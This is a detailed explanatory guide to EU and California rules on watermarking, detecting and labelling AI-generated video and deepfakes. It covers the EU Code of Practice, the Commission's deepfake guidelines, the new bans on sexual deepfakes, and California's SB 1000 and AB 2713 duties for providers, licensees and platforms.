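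Signatories' duties also cover other companies' marks. If a user uploads a clip from the Manchester app to the Madrid studio's service and asks for a new background, the studio should retain the existing metadata as far as technically feasible. IPTC (2026) notes that signatories must also prohibit users, in their terms and conditions, from intentionally stripping metadata. For free and open-source systems, a warning in the documentation is enough. Signatories may not offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to defeat the marks.

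A provider can buy its marking from a specialist or use marking supplied by the maker of the underlying model. This helps small companies, few of which could design a watermark that withstands compression and cropping. The provider can use the supplier's test results and documents to help show that it meets the EU standard.

### Detection access under the Code

A signatory to the European Commission's Code can release a detector as software, run it as an online service, or publish a specification from which others can build one. Access must be free in each case, except that a provider with fewer than one million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to someone who makes very heavy use of a detector that is expensive to run. The Madrid studio could use this exception, but the Manchester company has too many users (3 million).

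Authorities, media organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must always have free access to detection tools, with no limit on volume. Google has signed the Code, so it presumably has to let newsrooms and researchers check content in bulk, which its public SynthID site prohibits.

The general public must be able to use the detector if they may see the content. A provider may restrict access only if effective safeguards keep the content within a limited group. Where technically feasible, the results must show whether they come from metadata, a watermark or something else. A user can also ask for a signed record of the result, with a timestamp and a hash of the file. An editor could keep this as evidence that the newsroom checked a clip before broadcasting it.

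People will sometimes want to check sensitive footage, such as a leaked recording, so the Code limits what a detection service may do with uploads. The service must delete each file immediately after the check and may not use it for unrelated purposes. It may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse.

The Code also requires a replacement detector to perform at least as well as the old one and to read the marks in old clips. If a company closes without providing a replacement, it must hand any detector it developed itself to the authorities. The public could then lose the ability to check the company's videos, even though the watermarks would still be in them.

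Signatories have until February 2027 to make detectors easier to find. They can adopt a common access method that routes each query to the relevant company, put a publicly readable signpost in the file, join a shared detection service, or devise something comparable. A signpost seems simplest for someone checking a single clip, but it helps only if it survives the same editing as the watermark.

### Testing and records

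Signatories to the European Commission's Code must test their marks and detectors before launch and regularly afterwards, in conditions that resemble real use. They should measure how often the detector is wrong, using marked clips from their own system and other material. As far as possible, the test clips should be ones the company did not use to develop the system.

To test robustness, providers repeat the measurements after ordinary handling and after plausible attacks. Attackers may remove or copy a mark, or run a clip through another AI model to regenerate it without the watermark. Providers choose which attacks to test based on the content and how people are likely to share it. Outside experts may help, but the Code does not require them.

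The Code requires "low error rates" but sets no threshold. Providers use internal benchmarks until the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Code, endorses common ones. Two companies could therefore report good results from tests that cannot be compared. The Manchester company might test detection after light compression, while the Madrid studio might test it on copies that have passed through several messaging apps. An authority would have to run both watermarks through the same test to learn which was stronger.

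Signatories must also document how they carry out each measure, train the relevant staff, correct shortcomings that they find or others report, and give the authorities access to their documents and tools on a reasoned request. Small and medium-sized companies can keep simpler records and provide less training, but the Code does not lower the technical standard for them.

### What remains optional

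Several measures that would help viewers are voluntary. The European Commission's Code encourages providers to name the AI system and the company in the metadata, and to include a button that adds a visible label. Without that button, a deployer has to add the label with other software. Fingerprints, logs and forensic detectors are also optional.

Some of this was stricter in earlier versions. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the first draft, dated 17 December 2025, already said no single technique was sufficient. According to CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content*, that draft also expected fingerprinting or logging "where necessary". Digital Watch's *EU updates voluntary code for labelling AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the second draft, of 5 March 2026, centred on secure metadata and watermarks. A provider using a guide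 to either draft should check the guide against the final text of 10 June.

### The Code's legal weight

Six independent experts led the Code's drafting, which began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants in three rounds of consultation, according to the European Commission. On 8 July 2026 the Commission concluded that the Code adequately covered the relevant duties, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that view the next day. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives both dates.

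This finding makes the Code a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not guarantee compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, states in its recitals that such codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity. An authority could still find that a signatory had broken Article 50(2), for instance if its watermark failed in ordinary use.

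The European Commission plans to focus on whether companies that sign the Code have done what it requires. It expects other companies to show how their own methods meet the law, for example by comparing them with the Code measure by measure, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Signing has few disadvantages for a company that already uses both layers and offers a public detector, but a company with an unusual technique may prefer to show separately that it complies.

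### Who signed

The European Commission listed 103 signatories to the provider section on 18 November 2026. They include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, as well as Synthesia, which makes videos with synthetic presenters. The total is a poor guide to the market for video generators, because the section is also open to model makers and suppliers of marking tools. Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council are also among the signatories.

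Google signed the code with reservations. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) argued that more regulatory complexity could work against Europe's competitiveness goals, and that a flood of overlapping labels and legal notices would confuse people. The second objection applies more to visible labels than to machine-readable marks, which viewers see only if they look for them.

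The provider list did not include xAI, Amazon, Adobe, Runway, Midjourney, ElevenLabs, ByteDance or Kuaishou. Several of these are important in AI video, so the Code does not cover a sizeable part of the market. None of the eight is known to have publicly refused to sign. Article 50(2) binds all of them if they offer video generators in the EU, but a company can meet the legal standard without signing. A company that has not signed may also still use a watermark, since Massin names ElevenLabs among Google's partners on SynthID.

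### The status of the Guidelines

In July, the Commission approved only the content of the Guidelines and said it would adopt them formally once all the language versions were ready (European Commission, 2026). *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), the web page for the text, now describes them as adopted. The page offered 23 language versions when last updated on 5 November, but it gives neither a separate date of formal adoption nor a reference to the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

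The exact date of the guidelines matters little to a provider, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. But national authorities are likely to start from the guidelines, so a company that departs from them should record its reasons.

The European Commission wrote in the July text that it could impose common rules through an implementing act if a code proved inadequate. That passage is out of date because the European Union's amending regulation removed this power. The change has no immediate effect on providers, since the Commission had already found the Code adequate.

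### The transition that ended on 2 December

Under the AI Act as first adopted, Article 50 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to every system within its scope, whatever its launch date. The amending regulation, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers four more months for systems they had already placed on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

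Guides written before the final text may give an end date other than 2 December 2026. The Code's later deadline for access to watermark detectors does not extend the marking deadline.

The transition covered only marking and detection under Article 50(2). The provider of a chatbot that could also generate video had until December to mark the videos, but from 2 August the chatbot had to tell users that they were dealing with AI. The regulation is less clear about products that changed during the autumn. According to the recitals, a significant design change ends the grace period for high-risk AI systems, a separate category under the Act. The recital on generative systems has no such rule, so a company that replaced its video model in September could argue that it was still offering the same system.

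The European Commission does not directly address clips that older systems produced between August and December. But the marking duty did not yet apply to those systems, so their providers should not have to mark the clips now. An unmarked video that the Manchester app made in October is therefore not evidence of a breach. If the app generates an unmarked video today and no exemption applies, its maker has broken Article 50(2).

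## Labelling realistic video for viewers in the EU

Because viewers cannot see the provider's mark, Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to label deepfakes. The duty does not cover purely personal use or use that the law authorises for fighting crime.

A broadcaster must label a deepfake even if its editors have checked it carefully. The Act lets a newspaper publish an AI-written article on a matter of public interest without a label if somebody has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it, but it has no such exception for video.

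### The four elements of a deepfake

The AI Act's definition covers images, audio and video that AI has generated or manipulated. The content must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and it must be something that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission divides this into four elements, and a clip that lacks any of them is not a deepfake:

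- Resemblance. The clip is highly similar to its subject, judging by how far it reproduces the subject's distinctive features. It need not be identical.
- Existence. The subject exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed.
- A person, object, place, entity or event. "Entity" means an animal or other living thing, and "event" means any realistic scene, so this element excludes very little.
- False appearance. The clip could mislead somebody about its authenticity or truthfulness.

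A clip can be a deepfake because it is not authentic or because it is not truthful. Authenticity concerns where the content came from, for instance whether a real person spoke the words, while truthfulness concerns whether the facts are right. If a synthetic newsreader announces accurate election results, the report is truthful but the newsreader is not authentic, so the clip can still be a deepfake.

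The publisher's intentions are irrelevant, but the setting matters. Where an audience does not expect authenticity, as with special effects in a film, a clip might not falsely appear authentic. The Commission also rejects the "average" viewer as the test. A clip that children or elderly people are likely to see may count as a deepfake if it would fool them. In their *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026), the commercial television association ACT and seven other media bodies complained that this standard, already in the May draft, was lower than the one for chatbots. That is true, but the Act specifies a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person for chatbots and has no such words in its deepfake definition. Under the final text, deployers need consider only the audience they can reasonably foresee, so a company that shows a clip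 only to subscribers does not have to assume that the whole public will watch it.

Minor changes to real footage do not create a deepfake. The Commission's examples include removing a passer-by, adjusting the lighting and correcting colours, although substantial changes to the background of a news picture may count as a deepfake. The line is hard to draw because ordinary cameras now do so much processing. Meding and Sorge (2024) illustrate the problem with photographs of the moon from a Samsung phone, taken with and without its "Scene Optimizer", and with group photos in which software ensures everyone is smiling with their eyes open.

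### Can an invented person be "existing"?

"Existing" is the most disputed word in the definition of a deepfake. Suppose a clip shows a fictional nurse describing a fire at a fictional hospital. On the European Commission's reading, the clip can still be a deepfake because such a nurse and fire could plausibly exist.

The Commission argues that the duty also covers realistic video of invented people, because the rule is meant to reduce deception, manipulation and fraud as well as impersonation. An invented witness can mislead viewers as badly as a copy of a real one, and viewers can't easily tell which they are watching. If the duty covered only real people, an advertiser could avoid it by generating fictional people. The rule's wording also gives this reading some support, since a synthetic nurse resembles "existing persons" in the general sense that nurses exist.

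ACT and its co-signatories objected that the draft had departed from the text legislators adopted by replacing "existing" with the broader "realistic". EuroCommerce, the retailers' association, made a related complaint in *Concerns disproportionate broad scope AI Act Guidelines on transparency* (2026), asking the Commission to limit the duty to content with a genuine risk of deception. It cited a glossary from the Act's preparatory work that described deepfakes as showing people saying or doing things they never said or did, which implies a real victim.

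The critics have the stronger argument about the wording. If anything plausible counts as "existing", the word excludes little that the false-appearance element doesn't already exclude. The Commission's reading is also hard to reconcile with its own test for resemblance, under which the deployer compares the clip objectively with its subject. An invented nurse has no particular real counterpart to compare with the clip. But a court that gave more weight to the rule's purpose could well side with the Commission, since the critics' narrow reading would leave much deceptive video unlabelled.

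The consultation changed the wording only slightly. The think tank Interface's *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026) quotes the draft as covering anything that "can exist or could have existed in reality". The final version adds "plausibly". *Always read the label*, by the law firm Reed Smith, concludes that the Commission did not narrow the concept as the technology industry had hoped.

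Many clips of invented people fall outside the dispute because they also show something real. The Lisbon travel agency's fisherman is fictional, but the harbour town behind him exists, and viewers may take the scene for genuine footage of it. The narrow reading mainly helps deployers whose clips show invented people in unidentifiable settings, such as a synthetic presenter in a plain studio. Until the Court of Justice decides the point, a deployer who leaves such a clip unlabelled is relying on an argument that the Commission has already rejected.

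### How the definition applies to particular videos

The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Video | Deepfake? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A synthetic chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results | Yes | A realistic copy of a real person appears to give a speech |
| AI makes a film actor look decades younger | Yes | AI has altered an essential part of the performance |
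| A real, unaltered actor performs in front of a generated prairie or ancient city | No | Film audiences do not expect the background to be authentic |
| Mice argue in human language about cheese in an advertisement | No | The scene is impossible and misleads nobody |
| A real car appears on a generated road in an advertisement | No, unless the advert misleads viewers about the car | The background has little effect on how viewers judge the product |

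Reed Smith point out that consent has no bearing on whether content is a deepfake, although making the chief executive's video without it could break other laws. Even if the executive approved every word of the speech, the employees would still be watching a performance that never took place.

The Commission counts de-ageing, digital replicas of dead actors and fully synthetic actors as deepfakes because they affect how the audience perceives the performance itself. De-ageing is a more debatable example, since the Commission accepts that audience expectations matter, and someone watching a 70-year-old star play a 30-year-old presumably knows that the face is not authentic. For most films the practical effect is mild because the lighter rule for artistic works applies.

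Generated backgrounds don't need a deepfake label in fiction, but they can elsewhere. The Commission treats a manipulated image of two real footballers in front of what looks like a stadium as a deepfake. The difference seems to be that viewers could mistake the football scene for a record of a real event, while viewers don't expect a film set to show one.

Even in the advertisement with the mice, the image of the cheese could itself be a deepfake if AI made the product look better than it does in the shop. The car example should reassure many retailers. EuroCommerce had worried that retailers would have to label a generated living room around a sofa, but under the final text a real sofa in an artificial room needs no label if the picture represents the sofa accurately.

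### When and where the label must appear

Article 50(5) requires the deployer to inform people in a "clear and distinguishable manner" by the time they are first exposed to the content. The European Commission takes "clear" to mean noticeable and easy to understand, and "distinguishable" to mean that people can tell the notice apart from its surroundings. A sentence in the terms of use or a notice behind several menus is not enough. The deployer cannot rely on the provider's mark, because viewers should not need a tool or any special steps to learn that a video is a deepfake.

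The time of first exposure depends on the viewer. Someone scrolling through social media is first exposed when the clip appears in the feed, so a notice visible only after tapping "more" comes too late. Someone who joins a livestream after twenty minutes is first exposed when they join. If the deployer can reasonably foresee that viewers will join late, the Commission considers a label at the start insufficient and expects further labels later, where possible.

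Broadcasters opposed this during the consultation. ACT and the other associations argued that Article 50(5) sets the latest moment for disclosure and creates no continuous obligation. They are right that the Act does not require a permanent label for someone who has watched from the beginning. But a person who tunes in halfway through has not yet received any information, and repeating the label is the obvious way to provide it. The broadcasters' stronger, practical objection was that people would stop noticing warnings that appeared everywhere, as the European Broadcasting Union's lawyer Sophia Wistehube warned in *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026).

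The final Guidelines let the deployer choose the labelling method. For the travel agency's ten-second clip, the simplest solution is to keep the label on screen throughout. An hour-long broadcast could repeat it at intervals. If other companies distribute the video, the deployer should take proportionate steps to keep the label visible, for example by requiring this in its contract with a television channel.

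### The Code's placement rules and the EU icon

The second section of the European Commission's Code of Practice turns these principles into more concrete instructions. A deployer that signs it must follow these rules for an ordinary deepfake video:

- The main visual element of the label is the capital letters "AI", or the equivalent abbreviation if a national language law rules out English.
- The label is part of the picture, or is an overlay that looks to viewers as if it were.
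- It sits where nothing else covers it, for example in the top right corner, and remains readable against any background.
- It appears at the beginning, after interruptions such as advertising breaks, and at regular intervals where possible.
- It stays on screen long enough for people to notice it in normal viewing.

The Code sets no minimum size or duration for the label. It encourages signatories to display the label throughout the deepfake part of a video where that suits the context, which would also help keep it visible in screenshots and clips. A spoken notice can accompany the visual label but cannot replace it. For a video that stays within a company, such as the chief executive's message, the notice can appear in the player or in the room, as long as employees see it before the video starts.

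Signatories can design their own label or use the EU icon, which anyone can use for free and without attribution. The icon has three versions: "AI" with the word "generated", "AI" with "modified", and plain "AI", to which a deployer can add further information. The travel agency would use the "generated" version for its wholly synthetic fisherman. A company that had changed only a real speaker's face would use the "modified" version.

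The Commission tested several label designs on people in different member states, and those with a clear word such as "modified" were significantly easier to notice and clearer. The Code only encourages deployers to add such a word, so a signatory can comply with a label that just says "AI", which leaves viewers unsure whether the whole scene is synthetic or someone has only altered a face. Adding the word is free, so signatories have little reason to leave it out.

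Signatories also have to document how they label, in proportion to their size, and correct wrong or missing labels without undue delay when somebody reports them with evidence. Those that regularly make deepfakes need a process for checking the labels where appropriate. The law firm Bird & Bird suggests in *When marketing meets GenAI* that companies that haven't signed the Code should work through its requirements and record why they depart from any of them.

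### The lighter rule for films and satire

Article 50(4) has a lighter rule for deepfakes in "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" works, because a logo shown throughout a feature film would annoy most audiences. The deployer must still disclose that the work contains AI-generated or manipulated material, but may do so in a way that does not hamper the work's display or enjoyment.

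Under the European Commission's Code, a streaming service can place the label next to the video, where viewers see it without clicking. A cinema can put the notice on the ticket or at the entrance, and a distributor can print it on a disc's packaging. The Code also mentions end credits, although it requires disclosure by the time of first exposure and the credits appear after the film. End credits are therefore best used in addition to an earlier notice.

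The word "evidently" limits the rule considerably. The European Commission asks whether the audience can recognise the kind of work from its style, where it appears and what people expect there. If a satirical magazine, rather than the retired teacher in Dublin, published the realistic clip of the mayor falling off a bicycle, the clip would need the ordinary label because it could easily pass for news. The satire would be easier to see if the mayor fell into a giant pothole that the council had promised to repair. A work that is both informative and creative is treated as informative, so a documentary that recreates a historical speech may need the ordinary label.

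Advertisements often do not qualify for the lighter rule for evidently creative works, because it excludes content that is exclusively commercial and recognisable as such. The Commission rejects two typical formats: a teleshopping-style video in which synthetic customers demonstrate a product, and a video in which a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product, with the focus solely on what the product does. Creative effort alone does not make either format an evidently creative work.

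The Commission accepts that some advertisements might qualify for the lighter rule in specific situations. Reed Smith thinks advertising is unlikely ever to do so. A short comic film that mentions its sponsor only at the end would have a better case than most, but an advertiser who relied on the lighter rule would be taking a risk just to avoid showing a small icon. It is safer to use the ordinary label or to make an advert that is not a deepfake, like the one with the mice.

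### What platforms have to do

Article 50 puts no duty on platforms that only carry other people's videos, but Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act lists prominent markings on realistic fakes among the measures that the very largest platforms and search engines may use to reduce risks. This measure covers fakes made with any tool, including conventional editing software. A platform can choose other measures instead if they deal with the risk effectively.

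The European Commission combines these duties with a number of recommendations:

| Action | Status |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks from synthetic media | Required of very large platforms and search engines |
| Label realistic fakes prominently | One of the measures they may choose |
| Let users declare that an upload is a realistic fake | Optional |
| Preserve providers' marks and deployers' labels | Strongly encouraged for all platforms |
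| Process notices about illegal content | Required of all hosting services |
| Label deepfakes in the platform's own marketing | Required, because the platform is then a deployer |

If a very large platform offers a suitable labelling tool, a deployer can use it to meet its duty on that platform. The deployer remains responsible for the result, however, and a badge in the platform's interface does not appear on downloaded copies. The travel agency would do better to put the icon in the picture before uploading the clip, which also means it doesn't have to learn a different tool for every platform.

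Like a platform, a television channel does not become a deployer by showing somebody else's deepfake, although media law or professional standards may require it to add a label.

### Imagery that no label makes lawful

Labelling a deepfake does not make it legal. For example, an "AI-generated" caption is no defence to two bans that the European Union added to Article 5 of the AI Act, the Act's list of prohibited practices, and that have applied since 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material and has no exception for consent.

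The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained neither ban. The Council introduced both in March 2026, while Parliament added its own ban on non-consensual intimate content, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces the pressure for a ban to the controversy in late 2025 over sexualised images from Grok, xAI's chatbot.

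The bans cover more than apps that advertise "nudification". A provider may not offer a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material. Nor may it offer a general video generator if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The maker of the Manchester app falls under the second rule. Depending on the system, its safeguards could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse. The company could be in breach if it failed to close a known way around its filters, but not necessarily because of one isolated result.

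A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system in order to make the prohibited material, so producing it by accident is not a breach. The ban on intimate imagery does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a body. It also does not cover edits to existing intimate material, such as brightening the picture, that neither expose more of the person nor change the nature of the sexual activity. It does cover a realistic depiction of a person in an absurd setting. On this point the ban is stricter than the deepfake definition, under which an impossible scene may need no label.

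According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), companies that breach either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

Private users' position is less certain because the Act's exclusion for purely personal activity applies to deployers' obligations in general. There is a good argument that criminal conduct is never purely personal. Interface asked the Commission to confirm this for non-consensual sexual deepfakes, including those shared only in private chats, but the final Guidelines on Article 50 do not confirm it. A private person who used a nudification app might therefore escape the AI Act's ban on use, but could still be prosecuted under national criminal law, which the new bans leave in place.

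## Meeting California's disclosure and detection duties

A company that offers AI video in California has two main duties under the AI Transparency Act. It must put a mark, which the Act calls a latent disclosure, in the videos its system creates or alters, and it must give people a free tool to read that mark. For the Act's first two months, companies also had to offer users a visible label. That duty ended on 30 September 2026, but compliance checklists written that summer may still include it.

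The legislature passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942. AB 853, signed in October 2025, postponed the Act's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for download sites, large platforms and camera makers. SB 1000, signed on 30 September 2026, rewrote the provider's duties with immediate effect. AB 2713, signed the same day, revised the platforms' duties, which begin on 1 January 2027.

### What the latent disclosure must contain

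Under the text of SB 1000, which CalMatters reproduces, the disclosure must convey the following information, either directly or through a link to a permanent website:

- the provider's name;
- the name and version of the system;
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content;
- a unique identifier;
- whether the system created or altered the content;
- from 1 January 2029, whether the system's main purpose is to serve as assistive technology.

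The Act does not specify what the identifier must identify. Morgan Lewis interprets it as the content. That is also the safer design, because an identifier tied to a user's account could count as personal information, which the provider's detection tool is not normally allowed to display.

The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". It must also work with the provider's verification tool and comply or interoperate with widely recognised industry standards. A C2PA manifest could carry every field and meet the standards requirement, but it is easily lost. A watermark is more durable but often has room for only a short code. Because the disclosure may use a link, that code could lead to a permanent web page that lists the fields. A careful provider is therefore likely to use both a manifest and a watermark, the same two layers that the EU's Code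 of Practice requires.

These duties apply only as far as is technically feasible. Without that limit, few providers could comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, describes watermarking as in its infancy and warns that screenshots, compression and ordinary editing programs can remove a watermark relatively easily. It also describes how someone could easily fake a watermark by feeding a genuine video into a generator and getting it back unchanged except for the added watermark.

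Cost is now a weaker reason for leaving out the listed information in California. The original Act required that information only where including it was "technically feasible and reasonable", but SB 1000 removed "and reasonable". The European Commission, by contrast, accepts cost as a reason for leaving out marks in some low-risk cases.

The chairs of the group that drafted the marking section of the EU Code called the European rules "aligned" with California's in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, from Senator Becker's office. The rules are broadly aligned on the technology, but not on every detail. For example, California requires providers to name the company and the system in the metadata, while the Code only encourages it.

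### Edits that need no disclosure

SB 1000 exempts "minor modification" and defines it with a closed list:

- changing brightness, contrast or colour;
- sharpening;
- saturating;
- resizing a file;
- scaling;
- cropping;
- converting a file to another format;
- denoising, and removing background noise from audio.

California's list is easier to apply than the EU's exemption for standard editing because nobody has to judge whether an edit changed the clip's meaning. But it omits some edits that need no mark in the EU, such as limited stabilisation of shaky footage and blurring a face to protect somebody's privacy. A generative system that makes either edit apparently has to add a disclosure in California.

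California is more lenient than the EU about drastic edits, provided they are of a kind its law lists. Darkening a daytime street until it looks like night counts as a change of brightness, and cropping a second person out of an argument counts as cropping. The EU would require a mark if the darkening altered the message. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), a campaign group, objected to leaving minor modifications out of provenance information. A service that operates in both places can avoid most of these problems by marking an edit whenever either law requires it.

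### The visible label that became optional for providers

The *AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the California Business and Professions Code, required providers to offer users a manifest disclosure, or visible label, from 2 August to 30 September. The label had to identify the content as AI-generated, be clear and conspicuous, and be extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Users could decline the label, and anyone who wanted to pass off a synthetic clip as genuine would presumably have declined it.

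Senator Becker, who wrote both the original Act and SB 1000, argued that visible labels lead viewers to assume that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not that is true. TechNet welcomed the end of what it called "unfeasible" labelling requirements. CITED wanted to keep the option because a visible label is the quickest way for a consumer to learn where a video came from.

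Becker's argument is somewhat convincing against an optional label, since viewers can infer almost nothing about a clip from the label's absence. But it applies to marks too, because people can also misread a negative result from a detection tool. The practical loss is probably small, since honest users can add a caption with other software and providers may still offer their own label. OpenAI, for instance, tells users they can ask for a visible watermark on an image in their prompt. The Manchester company still has a good reason to keep a label button, because its professional customers in the EU have to label deepfakes.

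SB 1000 also deleted the Act's definitions of "latent" and "manifest", although the Act still requires a "latent disclosure". The Act previously defined "latent" as "present but not manifest", and there is no sign that the legislature now means anything else.

### What the verification tool must do

SB 1000 renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate, since the tool looks for the provider's own disclosures and need not recognise AI content in general. It must:

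- be free and publicly accessible;
- let people assess whether the provider's system created or altered an image, video or audio file, apart from minor modifications;
- show any system provenance data it finds, meaning information about the content's origin or authenticity that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user;
- let people upload content or provide a web link to it;
- support technology, including an application programming interface (API), that lets people use the tool without visiting the provider's website.

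The tool may show personal information only if the person concerned has expressly agreed. Before agreeing, that person must be told what the tool may reveal and that nobody can remove the information from copies already in circulation. A film-maker who wants their name attached to a clip could consent on those terms.

The provider may not collect, use, keep, sell or share personal information from the tool's users or the files they check, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. It may keep contact details for users who opt in to hearing from it. It also may not demand unnecessary personal information in return for access to the tool or the video generator. TechNet complained that the June draft left providers too little operational data to maintain and improve their tools. Providers have to rely partly on user feedback, which they must collect and, where relevant, act on.

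A provider may limit access to its detection tool to protect its system against demonstrable security risks or to prevent malicious use of the tool. An attacker with unlimited access could keep altering a watermarked clip until the detector stopped recognising it.

SB 1000 lets the Madrid studio send users to a third party's detection tool instead of building one, provided that the tool meets the Act's requirements, can read the studio's disclosures and is clearly accessible from the studio's interface. The EU Code would let the studio charge very heavy users, but California requires free access without exception.

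### How Google's and OpenAI's tools compare

Google has a checking service in its Gemini app as well as the public SynthID Detector site. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini service looks for SynthID watermarks and Content Credentials. It reports which parts of a video contain a watermark. If the file has credentials, users can see a summary of its editing history, whether AI was involved and which company signed the information. California requires detection tools to show this kind of provenance data.

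Some of the conditions fit the Act less well. Users must sign in and can check only one file at a time. A video must be shorter than 90 seconds and no larger than 100 MB. The quota is about ten video checks, or five minutes of footage, in 24 hours. Google could defend the quota as protection against people trying to defeat the watermark. The sign-in is harder to defend if it collects more personal information than a check requires.

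Google's instructions cover uploads but not web links. The Act requires a tool to let a user "upload content or provide" a link. Morgan Lewis treats both routes as compulsory, but the "or" could be read literally to let the provider choose one. The Gemini app lets people run a check without visiting a website, but the Act specifically mentions an API. Google may be relying on another service for links and API access. Its SynthID Detector site does not obviously provide either, since it also works through signed-in uploads.

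Google also tells Gemini users that if the service finds no SynthID watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the file. That claim is too strong, because Google admits in the same guidance that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations.

OpenAI's verification page checks files for SynthID watermarks and C2PA metadata from OpenAI's tools. OpenAI introduced it as a preview for images, and its help page now lists images and audio files. A provider whose system generates video needs a tool that accepts video as well.

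Early compliance was poor across the industry. In August 2026 the news site Indicator and the digital rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok, in what they called the first comprehensive census and evaluation of AI detection tools. Gonzalez reported in the trade publication Compliance Week that seven of the companies had no dedicated public detection tool, and that only one of the available detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

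The accuracy result comes from images, so it is weak evidence about video. Gonzalez adds that the lack of tools seemed to breach both California law and the EU AI Act, but the EU gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Some of the seven may have complied since then by directing users to someone else's tool.

### When a licensee removes the disclosure

Suppose the Manchester company licenses its system to a firm in San Diego that runs a birthday-greetings app. The firm alters the system so that it no longer adds disclosures, and a customer posts an unmarked clip of a famous singer congratulating a friend. The Manchester company has to act in this order:

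1. When it grants the licence, it tells the San Diego firm about the firm's obligations under the Act.
2. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December, it discovers what the firm has done. It has 72 hours to respond, until 9 a.m. on Thursday.
3. By then, it either terminates the firm's authorisation to use the system or sends a notice. The notice must state that the firm is in breach and that the provider has to report continued non-compliance to California's Attorney General.
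4. If it sends the notice at noon on Wednesday, the firm has 96 hours, until noon on Sunday, to restore the disclosures or stop using and offering the system. The firm must also report which of these it has done.
5. If no report arrives, or the report shows that the firm has done neither, the Manchester company reports the firm to the Attorney General. The Act sets no deadline for this step.

This procedure replaces a stricter rule in the original Act. Providers had to require licensees by contract to preserve the system's ability to add disclosures, and had to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled that ability. Under SB 1000, a licensee that refuses to restore it can keep using the system for up to seven days after the discovery, and even then the provider need not revoke the licence. But a licensee that broke the disclosure by accident can now repair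 it without losing its licence, and the state learns about those that refuse.

Even after these steps, the singer's clip can continue to circulate unmarked. If the San Diego firm removed only the metadata and left a watermark in the frames, the Manchester company's tool might still recognise the clip.

The procedure starts only when the provider *knows* that an identifiable licensee has modified the system. Morrison Foerster note that providers do not have to monitor or investigate their licensees. This spares small companies the expense, but it also favours companies that avoid finding out what their licensees do. The word "identifiable" helps the Zurich laboratory, which cannot know who has downloaded its weights. If the laboratory is a covered provider, it can put the required notice in the download licence.

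### Download sites

From 1 January 2027, download sites may not knowingly offer AI systems that place no disclosures, even if the download is free.

The 2026 bills did not change this rule's wording, but SB 1000 probably made it much broader by removing the user threshold. The rule could now cover thousands of obscure models that individuals have fine-tuned and uploaded.

It is also unclear what it means for bare weights to "place" a disclosure. If the mark comes from a separate program that runs after generation, a user can delete that program. A watermark trained into the weights is harder to remove, but a site that hosts the files must generate and check some videos to confirm that it works. Since the ban covers only what a site knowingly offers, most sites will probably ask uploaders for a declaration and act on complaints.

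### Large online platforms

Californians should start to see more visible notices from platforms in January. The duties apply to public-facing social media, file-sharing services, mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines if they distribute other people's content and had more than 2 million unique monthly users during the previous 12 months. A messaging service counts if users can send content to more than 100 people at once.

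Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a large platform must detect whether a clip has provenance data. Its interface must reliably indicate whether that data, or a digital signature, identifies the clip as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or recorded by a camera. It must also name the system or device, where applicable, and let users inspect the system provenance data on the platform, through a link or by downloading it.

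The platform may not knowingly strip system provenance data or digital signatures from content, as far as technically feasible. AB 2713 extended this ban to copies that users download, which should help when someone saves a clip from one service and posts it on another. The governor's office may have had this rule in mind when it announced a ban on deleting digital watermarks, but AB 2713 binds only large platforms, so a private person who crops or re-records a clip does not breach it.

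AB 2713 also changed the download option. AB 853 let a platform offer a copy of the clip with its data attached. The platform may now offer the data in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content. Otherwise somebody might use the credentials from a genuine news video to make a fake look authentic.

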